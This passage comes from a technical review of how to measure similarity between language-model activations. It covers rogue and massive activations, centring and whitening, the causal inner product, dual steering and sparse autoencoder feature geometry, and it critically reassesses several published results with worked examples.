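$$CC_i(u,v) = \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens and found that one to five "rogue dimensions" out of 768 often dominated the total. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was 0.89, and a single coordinate accounted for 76% of it. In layer 11 of XLNet, another language model, one coordinate accounted for 99.6%. The largest share in Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector, was 3%.

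A coordinate with the same large value for every token raises all the cosines but has little effect on their ranking, whereas one that varies widely between tokens can determine the ranking. Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinates, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained. In layer 11 of GPT-2, the new cosines explained 97% of the variance with one coordinate deleted, but only 35% with three deleted. In layer 11 of BERT, they explained 5% with one deleted, so a single coordinate largely determined which tokens looked similar. The rogue dimensions correlated strongly with punctuation and a token's position in the text.

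The average cosine can also be estimated from the mean activation $m$. The average dot product of two independently drawn activations is $\|m\|^2$, so if activations have roughly equal length $r$, the average cosine is about $(\|m\|/r)^2$. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, measured $\|m\|/r$ in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Excluding the first 16 token positions, the mean's length was 33–44% of the typical activation's length between layers 2 and 28, which corresponds to an average cosine of only about 0.11 to 0.19.

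In a copy of Phi-2 with random weights, the mean's share was larger, rising from 54% to 78% over the same layers. A large shared offset can therefore appear without training, so a high average cosine isn't evidence that a model has learned to represent its inputs as similar.

### Massive activations in recent models

Later research has focused on "massive activations", individual values far larger than the rest of their vector. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that they appear in nearly the same coordinates whatever the input. They occur at attention sinks, which are tokens (often the first in the text) that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as persisting across layers and acting like constant bias terms.

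Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, looked for massive activations in 24 checkpoints from eight recent families of open models, using 5,000 texts. Under the usual definition, a value must exceed 100 and be more than 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same token's vector. Twenty of the checkpoints met this definition. The largest values ranged from roughly 100 to 1,000 in the Qwen3.5 models to about 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B, and model size didn't predict them. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 7,968 but didn't meet the definition, because the median at that token was 13.9, which put the ratio below 1,000.

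Massive activations seem hard to remove by changing a model's architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that models of 160 and 290 million parameters developed the same kind of outlier inside a separate, protected channel added for their answer.

Chen and colleagues measured sizes rather than similarities, so their results don't establish that outliers dominate cosines as thoroughly in recent models as they did in BERT. The effect depends on which tokens a researcher includes. A comparison between two ordinary tokens may avoid the largest values, but an average over all tokens includes them. Suppose one token in a text of 100 has a value of 10,000 in some coordinate. It adds 100 to that coordinate of the average. If the other 4,095 coordinates of the average have a typical size of 1, their combined length is only about 64. Two otherwise unrelated texts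 that share this outlier would then have a cosine of about 0.71. Leaving out the first few positions, as Tuomi did, is a simple precaution.

### What centring and standardising change

Centring subtracts the mean activation from every vector. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Four inputs with activations $(50, \pm 20, \pm 1)$ illustrate the difference. The first coordinate is a shared offset, the second reflects the token's position in the text, and the third reflects the concept of interest.

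| Treatment | Cosine: same concept, different position | Cosine: different concept, same position |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.72 | 0.999 |
| Centred | −0.995 | 0.995 |
| Standardised | 0 | 0 |

Centring removes the offset, but position still dominates because its spread is 20 times that of the concept. Standardising gives the two equal weight, so agreement on one cancels disagreement on the other. It doesn't give the concept more weight than position, because the procedure has no information about which coordinate is of interest.

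Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardising brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity. It also removed an apparent decline in the quality of later layers, which the rogue dimensions had caused.

Both treatments depend on the data used to compute them. Tuomi found that in Phi-2, the mean directions for two sets of prose, measured after normalisation, had a cosine similarity of 0.97–0.98. The similarity was 0.76–0.84 between prose and code, and 0.02–0.05 between prose and a single repeated token. If a dataset mixes prose and code, subtracting one overall mean therefore leaves a systematic difference between the two groups.

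Standardising also depends on the coordinate axes. Rotating the residual stream and its weights together preserves raw and centred cosines but can change standardised ones, because the variances are then measured along different axes. Whitening avoids this dependence by also removing correlations between coordinates. Standardising makes most sense when the distortion comes from a few individual coordinates, as it does with massive activations. Standardising also enlarges coordinates that barely vary, which may contain mostly noise.

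### The same circuits in fifteen formats

Distances between activations sometimes mainly reflect a real property of the input other than the one under study. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, wrote the same logic-circuit problems in 15 formats, including plain English, Boolean expressions, matrices and a Lisp-like notation. The task in each problem was to count how many outputs would change if one input were flipped. They ran the prompts through Qwen3-32B and averaged the hidden states over all tokens.

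The averages clustered by format. The silhouette score for this grouping was 0.944 at layer 0, 0.931 at layer 64 (the last), and at least 0.82 at all five sampled layers. At layer 64, differences between formats accounted for 96.8% of the variance. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model never merges the formats into a shared representation of the problem, and that this helps explain why its accuracy varies so much across formats.

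The strong clustering doesn't support that conclusion, as the four-input example above shows. If the second coordinate represents format instead of position, grouping the inputs by format gives a silhouette of 0.95, with 99.8% of the variance between formats. Yet one probe on the third coordinate can classify the concept perfectly in both formats. The remaining 3.2% of the variance in Qwen3-32B could similarly contain a shared representation of the circuits. A direct test would be to train a probe for some property of the circuit on fourteen formats and try it on the fifteenth.

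The score at layer 0 is also a reason for caution, because the model has done no processing yet and the average state is just an average of token embeddings. Prompts in different formats use different symbols, and many begin by naming their format, so they would separate at layer 0 in any model.

The clustering also doesn't explain the differences in accuracy. Qwen3-32B solved only 12.5% of the problems written as step-by-step signal traces, but it solved 100% of those written as Boolean expressions, 93.75% in the Lisp-like notation and 88.75% in English, even though these three formats also formed separate clusters.

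Averaging over tokens may have increased the separation in the middle layers. Chen and colleagues recorded an activation value of 35,328 in Qwen3-32B. If one token per prompt has such a value, it adds about 140 to the average for a Boolean expression with 253 tokens, the mean length, but only 18 for a matrix with 1,988. Prompts of different lengths would then be far apart along that coordinate whatever their content. This can't explain the separation at layer 0, but it would be worth repeating the analysis without the outlier tokens to check whether it affects the middle layers.

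### Layer, token position and pooling

Instead of averaging over tokens, researchers can use only the last token's state. At layer 0, that state is the embedding of a single token, perhaps a full stop, and contains almost no information about the text. Attention then brings in information from earlier tokens. An average over tokens already reflects the text's vocabulary at layer 0. So a concept can seem to form gradually in the last token's state but to be present from the start in the average.

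Saglam and colleagues studied the last token's states in 11 models, from GPT-2 to the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3, using scientific abstracts from six fields as input. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they used a hard-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that penalizes errors extremely heavily, to look for a hyperplane separating the two. Average accuracy rose with depth and came close to 100%. The main exception was computer science versus electrical engineering and systems science, which overlap heavily.

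They masked words in order of rarity to test whether a few technical terms were responsible for the separability. The exceptional pair became inseparable at 10% of words masked, but the other pairs remained highly separable up to 50–60%, so the information is evidently spread across much of the text.

High-dimensional points are easy to separate, so the accuracy figures need some care. Saglam and colleagues left out two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts for this reason, noting that any labelling becomes separable when there are fewer points than dimensions. Even with more points than dimensions, a random division into two groups can be separable. For $N$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions, the chance is even when $N = 2(d+1)$. In Mistral Small 3, which has 5,120 dimensions, that is about 10,000 abstracts, or 5,000 per field. Their cap was 20,000 per field, so the larger fields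 have enough abstracts to avoid this problem, but a pair of small ones might not. The number of dimensions may also partly explain why larger models separated the fields better, but it doesn't explain the rise with depth, since the number of points and dimensions stays the same across layers. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels would show how much separation comes from dimension alone.

In the Gemma models, separability went up and down between layers instead of rising steadily. Saglam and colleagues attribute this to the models' alternating between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend only to nearby tokens. A result from one layer may therefore not hold even in the next.

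Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, followed seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and credibility, through every layer of 35 models with up to 14 billion parameters. For two contrasting sets of texts $A$ and $B$, the separation at layer $l$ is

$$S(l) = \frac{\|\bar h_A - \bar h_B\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{tr}\,\Sigma_A + \text{tr}\,\Sigma_B\right)}}.$$

The numerator is the distance between the two mean states. In the denominator, $\text{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the variance within a set, summed over all coordinates. Residual vectors grow with depth, so without the division almost any distance would seem to grow too. In Phi-2, Tuomi found that the vectors' average length rose from 26 at layer 2 to 132 at layer 28.

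This measure, like the silhouette score, shrinks when irrelevant coordinates add variance, even if a linear probe separates the classes just as well. Henry acknowledges that two layers with the same $S$ can differ in how separable the classes are.

The separation curve often had more than one peak, with an average of 2.2 regions per concept in each model. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the concept of temporal order peaked at layer 4 and again at layer 12. A study that reports only the best layer would miss one of these peaks. But the number of regions depends on the minimum height set for a peak. Across the seven concepts in GPT-2 XL, a threshold of 10% of the maximum gave 7 regions in total, and a threshold of 0.5% gave 10.

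The direction that separates a concept also changes with depth. Across 34 cases with several peaks, the mean cosine between the shallow and deep directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 depending on the concept, compared with typically about 0.02 for random directions. So the directions are related but far from identical, and the angle between "negation" and "credibility" at one layer may differ at another. It is unclear from these data whether a model has two separate representations or one that gradually rotates.

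Henry predicted that concepts would appear in a consistent order across models. The median rank correlation with the consensus order was 0.05 when each concept's main peak was chosen by a composite score, and 0.43 when it was the tallest peak. Henry treats the first figure as primary and considers the prediction unsupported. None of the seven predictions published before the analysis was confirmed.

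All of these results come from the final token of each text, which may be the wrong place to look for some concepts. Henry cites Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction but refusal at the last token of the text that follows it.

### What raw activations can establish alone

If a linear probe keeps working when the format, length and vocabulary change, those factors can't explain its success. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the information may be encoded nonlinearly or at another token.

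Distances and cosines in raw space show what dominates the activations, which may not be what the model uses. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero in the last four layers of their models and measured how much the predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosines were not the ones that most influenced the predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT.

A component can also be nearly useless for telling inputs apart and still be essential to the computation. Tuomi found this for the mean direction in Phi-2, which keeps most MLP neurons from activating. Removing each activation's component along that direction at layer 10 raised the share of strongly active neurons from about 1% to nearly 10% and changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.52, compared with 0.02 for an equally large change in a random direction. Moving the component onto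 a random direction without changing its size did about as much damage as removing it.

Tuomi found the mechanism in every model family examined except OPT, where another constant term cancels the mean. Researchers can therefore subtract the mean when comparing activations, but should normally leave it in when running the model.

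## Which inner product should define the angle between two concepts?

Centring and standardising change the vectors, but the comparison still uses the ordinary (Euclidean) dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. Any symmetric positive definite matrix $M$ also gives an inner product, $u^\top M v$, which defines lengths and angles. Two concepts can be orthogonal under one choice of $M$ and closely aligned under another.

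A language model's outputs don't favour any of these choices. Let $h$ be the final activation and $u_y$ the unembedding vector of token $y$, so that the token's logit is $h^\top u_y$. If we replace $h$ by $Ah$ and $u_y$ by $A^{-\top}u_y$, for any invertible matrix $A$, then

$$(Ah)^\top (A^{-\top}u_y) = h^\top A^\top A^{-\top} u_y = h^\top u_y,$$

so every logit stays the same. For example, suppose two tokens have the unembedding vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the activation is $(2,3)$, which gives logits of 2 and 3. One such change turns the token vectors into $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and the activation into $(2,1)$. The logits are still 2 and 3, but the cosine between the tokens has risen from 0 to 0.71.

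Adding the same vector to every token's unembedding also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it raises all the logits equally. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the training objective depends on the unembeddings only through the probabilities. Training therefore can't determine which set of angles is the meaningful one.

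This choice affects Euclidean angles but not whether a linear probe can read a concept. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch choose an inner product that makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal, which they call a causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. For example, gender and the choice between English and French are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable.

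In this framework, each concept $W$ has a reading direction $r_W$ and a steering direction $s_W$. Differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" share the reading direction. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are proportional to $h^\top r_W$, so $r_W$ works as a probe. Adding $s_W$ to $h$ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds for any separable concept $Z$. This requires $s_W^\top r_W > 0$ and $s_W^\top r_Z = 0$.

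Park, Choe and Veitch prove that, given enough separable concepts, the matrix $M$ of a causal inner product converts the direction used to read a concept, $r_W$, into the direction used to steer it, $s_W = M r_W$. In suitably transformed coordinates the two directions are the same, so one vector can be used for both.

Finding $M$ by checking thousands of concepts against one another would be impractical. They instead assume that if we draw a token uniformly from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us almost nothing about its gender. More precisely, $s_W^\top u$ and $s_Z^\top u$ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary when $W$ and $Z$ are separable. This restricts $M$ considerably, but leaves one free scale factor per dimension. They have no principle for choosing these factors and set them all to 1, which gives

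$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. One gets the same result by whitening the vocabulary with $g_y = \Sigma^{-1/2}(u_y - \bar u)$, where $\bar u$ is the mean unembedding vector, and taking ordinary dot products between differences of the new vectors. This inner product also removes the original ambiguity. If we transform all the unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix, $\Sigma$ changes to match, and $\langle u, v\rangle_C$ stays the same.

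Suppose the vocabulary contains only "king" at $(0,0)$, "queen" at $(1,0)$, "roi" at $(1,1)$ and "reine" at $(2,1)$. The gender direction is $(1,0)$ and the language direction is $(1,1)$, with a Euclidean cosine of 0.71. The inverse covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ -4 & 8 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the causal inner product of the two directions is 0. The steering direction for gender is $\Sigma^{-1}(1,0)^\top = (4,-4)$. Adding it to $h$ raises the logit of "queen" by 4 relative to "king", but leaves "roi" and "king" level.

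The example works because the vocabulary contains every combination once. If we delete "reine" and recompute the covariance, the cosine between the same two directions becomes 0.5. The estimate therefore depends on which words are single tokens in the vocabulary, as well as on what the concepts mean.

### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park, Choe and Veitch tested the method on LLaMA-2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They chose 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, gender and translation between languages, and represented each with 4 to 63 word pairs. To check that a concept had a consistent direction, they left out one pair at a time, averaged the differences between the words in the remaining pairs, and projected the omitted pair's difference onto that average. For 26 concepts, the omitted pairs lined up with this direction much better than 100,000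 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, such as "bus" and "seats".

Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, while related concepts, such as the verb forms, were aligned. The Euclidean inner product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal, perhaps because initialisation or training favoured unembedding vectors with similar variance in all directions. But the causal inner product gave more sensible results in some cases. Under the Euclidean inner product, the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts, and English-to-French looked unrelated to French-to-German even though both involve French.

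In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still captured these relationships, but the Euclidean one didn't. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to produce logits, and Park, Choe and Veitch suggest that this may make the origin of the space meaningful.

They also tested steering with 15 prompts that LLaMA-2 would complete with "king". Adding the gender direction raised the logit of "queen" relative to "king" but barely changed the logit of "King" relative to "king". This adds little independent evidence because final-layer logits are linear in $h$. Adding a vector $s$ changes the difference between two logits by exactly $s^\top(u_1 - u_2)$, whatever the prompt, so the experiment measures the same inner products again. The effect on the most likely words does depend on the prompt. After "Long live the", "queen" became the top prediction at a moderate strength, and "king" eventually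 dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "queen" did not come first at any strength tested, though "woman" did at the highest two.

### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts have no natural opposite. For example, there is no obvious counterpart to pair with each animal word. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extend the framework to such concepts. In the whitened space, they look for a vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ whose dot product with a token's vector is a fixed positive number for animal words and zero for other words, so its length matters as well as its direction.

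A category with several members then corresponds to the polytope whose corners are the members' vectors. If the model can give the members any combination of probabilities, this polytope is a simplex, the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron. For example, the simplex for mammal, bird, reptile and fish is a tetrahedron.

For a hierarchy, the framework predicts that a parent's vector is orthogonal to the difference between child and parent:

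$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}).$$

The idea is that going from "animal" to "mammal" adds detail without changing how much of an animal the thing is. If $\ell_{\text{animal}} = (1,0)$, then $\ell_{\text{mammal}}$ could be $(1,1)$ and $\ell_{\text{bird}}$ could be $(1,-1)$. Subtracting $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ from either one leaves a vector orthogonal to $\ell_{\text{animal}}$. The claim of orthogonality applies only to these differences, and the mammal and animal vectors themselves are 45 degrees apart.

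Park, Choe and colleagues used the noun hierarchy of the lexical database WordNet to estimate vectors for 957 concepts in Gemma, and reported finding the predicted simplices and right angles. The published version adds results for LLaMA-3.

### The same geometry for nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether this geometry would also appear where there was no hierarchy. They reran the original code with the same settings on two new sets of words. One set divided emotion words into six groups, including joy and sadness. The other had five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated words each, the first of which included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

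The nonsense categories produced the same right angles and simplices as the animal categories. The animal categories also kept this geometry when Golechha and colleagues replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one, so the pattern can't come from training.

Whitening explains most of this. If the vocabulary had no more tokens than the space has dimensions, whitening could make all the token vectors mutually orthogonal. Suppose they also have length 1, and let a concept's vector be the mean of its words' vectors. For a set $S$ of $n$ words and any subset $T$, the means $m_S$ and $m_T$ satisfy

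$$m_S^\top m_T = \frac{1}{n} = m_S^\top m_S, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m_S^\top (m_T - m_S) = 0.$$

The hierarchical right angle therefore holds for any set of words and any subset of it. Golechha and colleagues make the same point with six letters of the alphabet sorted into invented categories such as "bleggs" and "rubes".

Real vocabularies have more tokens than the space has dimensions, so whitening can't make all the tokens exactly orthogonal. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly orthogonal. Their cosines have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.02 between two concepts is therefore no evidence that the model learned to separate them.

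The simplices are even easier to obtain, because four points form a tetrahedron unless they all lie in one plane, and random points in thousands of dimensions almost never do. A new random point also has essentially no chance of falling inside the polytope. The points for "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot" would form a tetrahedron even if they lay along a line with a little noise, so finding a simplex doesn't rule out a graded concept.

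One of the critique's objections is weaker. Words for joy had projections close to zero on the sadness axis, and Golechha and colleagues argue that they should be negative because joy and sadness are opposites. But a vector for "is a sadness word" should give zero for every word outside the category, whether it is an opposite like "bliss" or unrelated like "toaster". Negative projections would be right for a scale running from sad to happy.

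A reader commenting on the critique raised a different problem with the original plots. The words used to estimate the animal direction include the mammals, so mammals score highly on both the animal and mammal directions by construction. The nonsense version has the same problem because the words in one random category also help define the overall direction.

The critique shows that near-orthogonality and simplices are not evidence of a learned hierarchy. It doesn't refute the theorems, which derive the geometry that follows if the required vectors exist. It also does little to weaken the earlier leave-one-out test of word pairs, because arbitrarily paired words would usually fail that test. The difference for one such pair would have almost no projection on the average difference of the others. Categories could be checked in a similar way by holding out words. A vector estimated from some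 mammals should score highly on other mammals, but one estimated from "toaster" and "penguin" shouldn't predict "jelly".

Golechha and colleagues also point out that the framework covers few concepts. It defines concepts through pairs of single-token outputs, so it's unclear how to apply it to sycophancy or truthfulness. Even "king" and "queen" can differ in more than gender, since they are also different playing cards.

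The geometry may still reflect hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) predicts hierarchical geometry from how often words appear near one another. In word2vec embeddings, successive principal components separated branches of the WordNet hierarchy from coarse to fine, and the pattern extended to language models. Principal components are orthogonal by construction, so the evidence for hierarchy is which words they separate. The paper concludes that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

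### What whitening does to agreement with human ratings

Separable concepts, which can vary independently, can still go together in practice. For example, a kind person can have hard hands, but people tend to rate soft things as kind. The causal inner product makes separable concepts orthogonal, so it may remove associations that are part of how people use the words.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) tested this in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*. They used a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. Each word received an average of 24 ratings on each scale, and the analysis covered 301 words and 28 scales. For each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, normalised the difference between the two words' token embeddings in a model, and averaged the results to get a direction. They then measured the cosine between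 each word's embedding and that direction, and correlated these cosines with the human ratings.

In Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales. Whitening the embeddings reduced the average correlation by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues interpret this as a loss of real semantic structure, because human judgements draw on the variance that the scales share.

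Other results support this interpretation. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the unwhitened cosine between two scales' directions predicted the correlation between people's ratings on those scales well ($r = 0.76$). Three principal components together accounted for 40–55% of the variance in the words' scores on the 28 scales, compared with about 11% if the scales were unrelated.

Noise could also explain the 20% fall. Whitening, like standardising, can amplify noise, here in the directions along which the vocabulary barely varies. Averaging ten antonym pairs gives only a rough estimate of a direction in thousands of dimensions, so the amplified noise could reduce the correlations by itself. Varying the amount of whitening, or using more antonym pairs, would help distinguish the effect of noise from a loss of meaning.

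The result is compatible with Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that standardising improved agreement with human judgements. Their activations had outlier coordinates, which standardising corrects, and standardising leaves the correlations between coordinates unchanged.

Kozlowski and colleagues also moved word embeddings along one scale and asked the model about another. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to associate it with "kind" rather than "cruel". Across pairs of scales, these side effects grew with the cosine between the scales' directions, reaching about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model. Some of this follows from geometry, because moving a word one unit along one direction also moves it along the other by the cosine of the angle between them. But the change had to pass through the whole network before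 it affected the answer, so the result is evidence that Euclidean angles in the embedding space can predict behaviour, even though training doesn't in principle fix those angles.

The better inner product therefore depends on the question. Whitening is useful for finding a direction that changes gender without changing language, but a study of which concepts the model associates with each other should also keep the unwhitened result.

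### Measuring distance by the change in the output

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the single inner product. Two final activations count as close if they produce similar probabilities for the next token. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become less alike.

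Softmax converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. If $F(h) = \log \sum_y e^{h^\top u_y}$ is the logarithm of that total, the divergence between the outputs of two activations is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_h \,\|\, P_{h'}) = F(h') - F(h) - \nabla F(h)^\top (h' - h).$$

For a small change $\delta$, this is approximately $\tfrac12 \delta^\top C(h)\,\delta$, where $C(h)$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's token probabilities at $h$. This matrix defines an inner product that changes with the context. Directions that affect only very unlikely tokens have almost no length.

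In the earlier example, if the model gives "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" equal probability, this geometry makes the gender and language probes orthogonal. If the context rules out "reine" and leaves the other three equally likely, the cosine between the probes is 0.5. The angle between two concepts may therefore depend on the context.

The gradient $\phi(h) = \nabla F(h)$ is the average unembedding vector of the next token, weighted by its probability. It gives a second set of coordinates for the same distributions, but a straight line between two distributions passes through different intermediate distributions in each set. Suppose one context gives "Paris" 89%, "Berlin" 1% and "the" 10%, and another swaps the probabilities of the two cities. The midpoint of the activations gives 33%, 33% and 35%, so "the", which is plausible in both contexts, becomes the most likely word. The midpoint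 of the average unembedding vectors gives 45%, 45% and 10%, the ordinary average of the two distributions. Park, Nief and colleagues found the same contrast in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text. Images of a black-and-white dog became much more likely halfway between the activations for "a black dog" and "a white dog" than at either end.

This distinction affects steering. Researchers commonly steer by adding a linear probe $\beta$ to $h$, as if it were itself an activation. Park, Nief and colleagues regard this as a mismatch and propose adding it in the second set of coordinates, a method they call dual steering:

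$$\phi(h_t) = \phi(h_0) + t\beta.$$

For example, suppose "father", "mother" and "friend" have the unembedding vectors $(-1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The gender probe is $(2,0)$, and we steer until "father" and "mother" are equally likely.

| | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 69% | 1% | 30% |
| Probe added to the activation | 18% | 18% | 64% |
| Probe added to the average unembedding vector | 35% | 35% | 30% |

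Adding the probe to the activation leaves the logit of "friend" unchanged, but its probability more than doubles because the probabilities of the other two tokens fall so much. Whitening the three-word vocabulary gives the same steering direction, so it doesn't help. Park, Nief and colleagues identify this weakness in the earlier work on the causal inner product, which evaluated steering by differences between logits.

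Among all activations with a given probe reading, the one whose output has the smallest KL divergence from the original provably lies on the dual steering path, if such a minimum exists. If the output probabilities also separate into a part for the concept and a part for everything else, this activation changes everything else the least. The proof assumes that the probe captures the concept perfectly, which a probe trained on limited data may not do.

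To follow the path, their algorithm takes small steps $\Delta h$ that solve $C(h)\,\Delta h = \varepsilon\beta$. In a context where every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, $C(h)$ equals $\Sigma$, and the step points along $\Sigma^{-1}\beta$, the steering direction from the causal inner product. The older method thus corresponds to the first step from such a context. In practice, models often give one token nearly all the probability, and $C(h)$ then contains almost no variation along the concept. Park, Nief and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $C(h)$, which keeps the equation solvable but makes the path approximate.

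The experiments covered four language concepts in Gemma-3-4B, such as changing "maintain" to "maintains", and visual concepts in MetaCLIP-2. Dual and ordinary steering both raised the target concept's probability to nearly 1, but dual steering generally changed the rest of the distribution less. It is designed to keep the KL divergence for the other tokens small, so the smaller divergence is expected. It also preserved the ranking of those tokens better, which is a more independent result. Ordinary steering still did well in some cases, particularly when the probe was the difference between the mean activations for the two values of the concept.

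The language experiments used contexts in which the three most likely tokens all belonged to one side of the concept and had a combined probability of at least 70%. They measured only the effect on the next token, so they don't show whether dual steering improves longer text.

The theory applies directly only to vectors that feed into a softmax. Most interpretability researchers study earlier layers, whose activations pass through further nonlinear computation before the model produces logits. Park, Choe and Veitch made no claim about those layers, so whitening their activations with the unembedding covariance has no comparable justification. A researcher can still change an activation in an earlier layer, run the rest of the model and measure the KL divergence of the output, as Tuomi did for the mean direction in Phi-2. But the simple formula for $C(h)$ no longer applies, and the researcher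 has to run or differentiate the later layers to find the effect of each direction.

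## What does a sparse feature dictionary do to concept geometry?

A sparse autoencoder lets us compare concepts either by the angles between its features' decoder directions or by the similarity between the feature codes of different inputs. In the earlier two-feature example, the decoder directions had a cosine of −1 and the feature codes had a cosine of 0 for the same pair of concepts.

### Decoder directions and feature codes

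Suppose two inputs have the codes $f$ and $f'$. Measured from the offset $b_d$, the dot product of their reconstructions is

$$(\hat x - b_d)^\top(\hat x' - b_d) = \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, f'_j\,(d_i^\top d_j).$$

The dot product of the codes, $\sum_i f_i f'_i$, keeps only the terms with $i = j$. Comparing codes therefore treats all features as orthogonal, even if their decoder directions are nearly the same.

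Suppose 12 features point 30 degrees apart around a circle, and each input activates only the nearest one. The decoder directions of neighbouring features have a cosine of 0.87, and those of opposite features have a cosine of −1. But no two features ever fire together, so any two inputs that activate different features have codes with a cosine of 0. The ring has become 12 points that are all equally far apart.

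A softer encoder might activate two neighbouring features for an input that falls between them. The codes for inputs at 15 and 45 degrees would then have one feature in common and a cosine of 0.5. The input at 15 degrees would still have a cosine of 0 with the inputs at both 75 and 195 degrees, although the one at 75 is much closer. The code would therefore show which inputs are close neighbours but not how far apart the others are.

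### Structure among decoder directions

*The Geometry of Concepts* looks for structure among the decoder directions of SAEs for Gemma-2-2b, starting with analogies. If a single direction represents "capital of", the difference between "Vienna" and "Austria" should resemble the difference between "Bern" and "Switzerland". The four points form a parallelogram if the differences are equal, and a trapezoid if they are only parallel. The researchers computed the difference between every pair of vectors and grouped these differences with k-means, expecting each group to correspond to one relation.

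This search found mostly noise among the decoder directions. To find out why, the researchers examined the model's early-layer activations for word pairs with known relations, and the shapes these formed were usually far from parallelograms too. At layer 0, the main component of the differences tracked the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. In one group of four words, "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three, which distorts the shape.

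They removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which looks for directions $w$ that maximise

$$\frac{w^\top S_B\, w}{w^\top S_W\, w}.$$

Here $S_B$ is the covariance between the groups and $S_W$ is the covariance within them. Word length varies a lot among pairs with the same relation, so LDA gives it little weight. After the projection, the groups were much tighter and the parallelograms and trapezoids much clearer.

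This is weaker evidence than it looks, because LDA is given labels for which pairs share a relation. As with the classifiers that Saglam and colleagues trained on scientific abstracts, even arbitrary groups can look clearly separated when there are fewer vectors than dimensions. A stronger test would fit LDA on some word pairs, check whether new pairs fall into the right groups, and repeat the procedure with shuffled labels. The researchers also demonstrated this step on activations rather than decoder directions, so it doesn't establish that SAE features form parallelograms, although the abstract presents parallelograms as part of the features' structure.

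The evidence for larger groups of features is better. The researchers ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of about 16,000 layer 12 features fired in each block of 256 tokens. They then grouped features that tended to fire in the same blocks, measuring association with the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. When they made two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. When they made three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

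This grouping used no information about decoder directions, but it was still related to them. Its agreement with a second grouping, based on decoder cosines, was 954 standard deviations higher than its agreement with shuffled versions of that grouping. A classifier could also predict a feature's group from its decoder direction, beating the same test on random directions by 74 standard deviations. These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure the strength of the relationship.

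They don't explain it either. Tuomi's measurements in Phi-2 suggest a simple possible explanation. The mean activations for prose and code pointed in noticeably different directions, so a feature that fires mainly on code could reduce the reconstruction error by including part of that difference in its decoder direction. Code features would then point in similar directions even if they had nothing else in common. Subtracting the mean activation for each type of document before training the SAE would test this.

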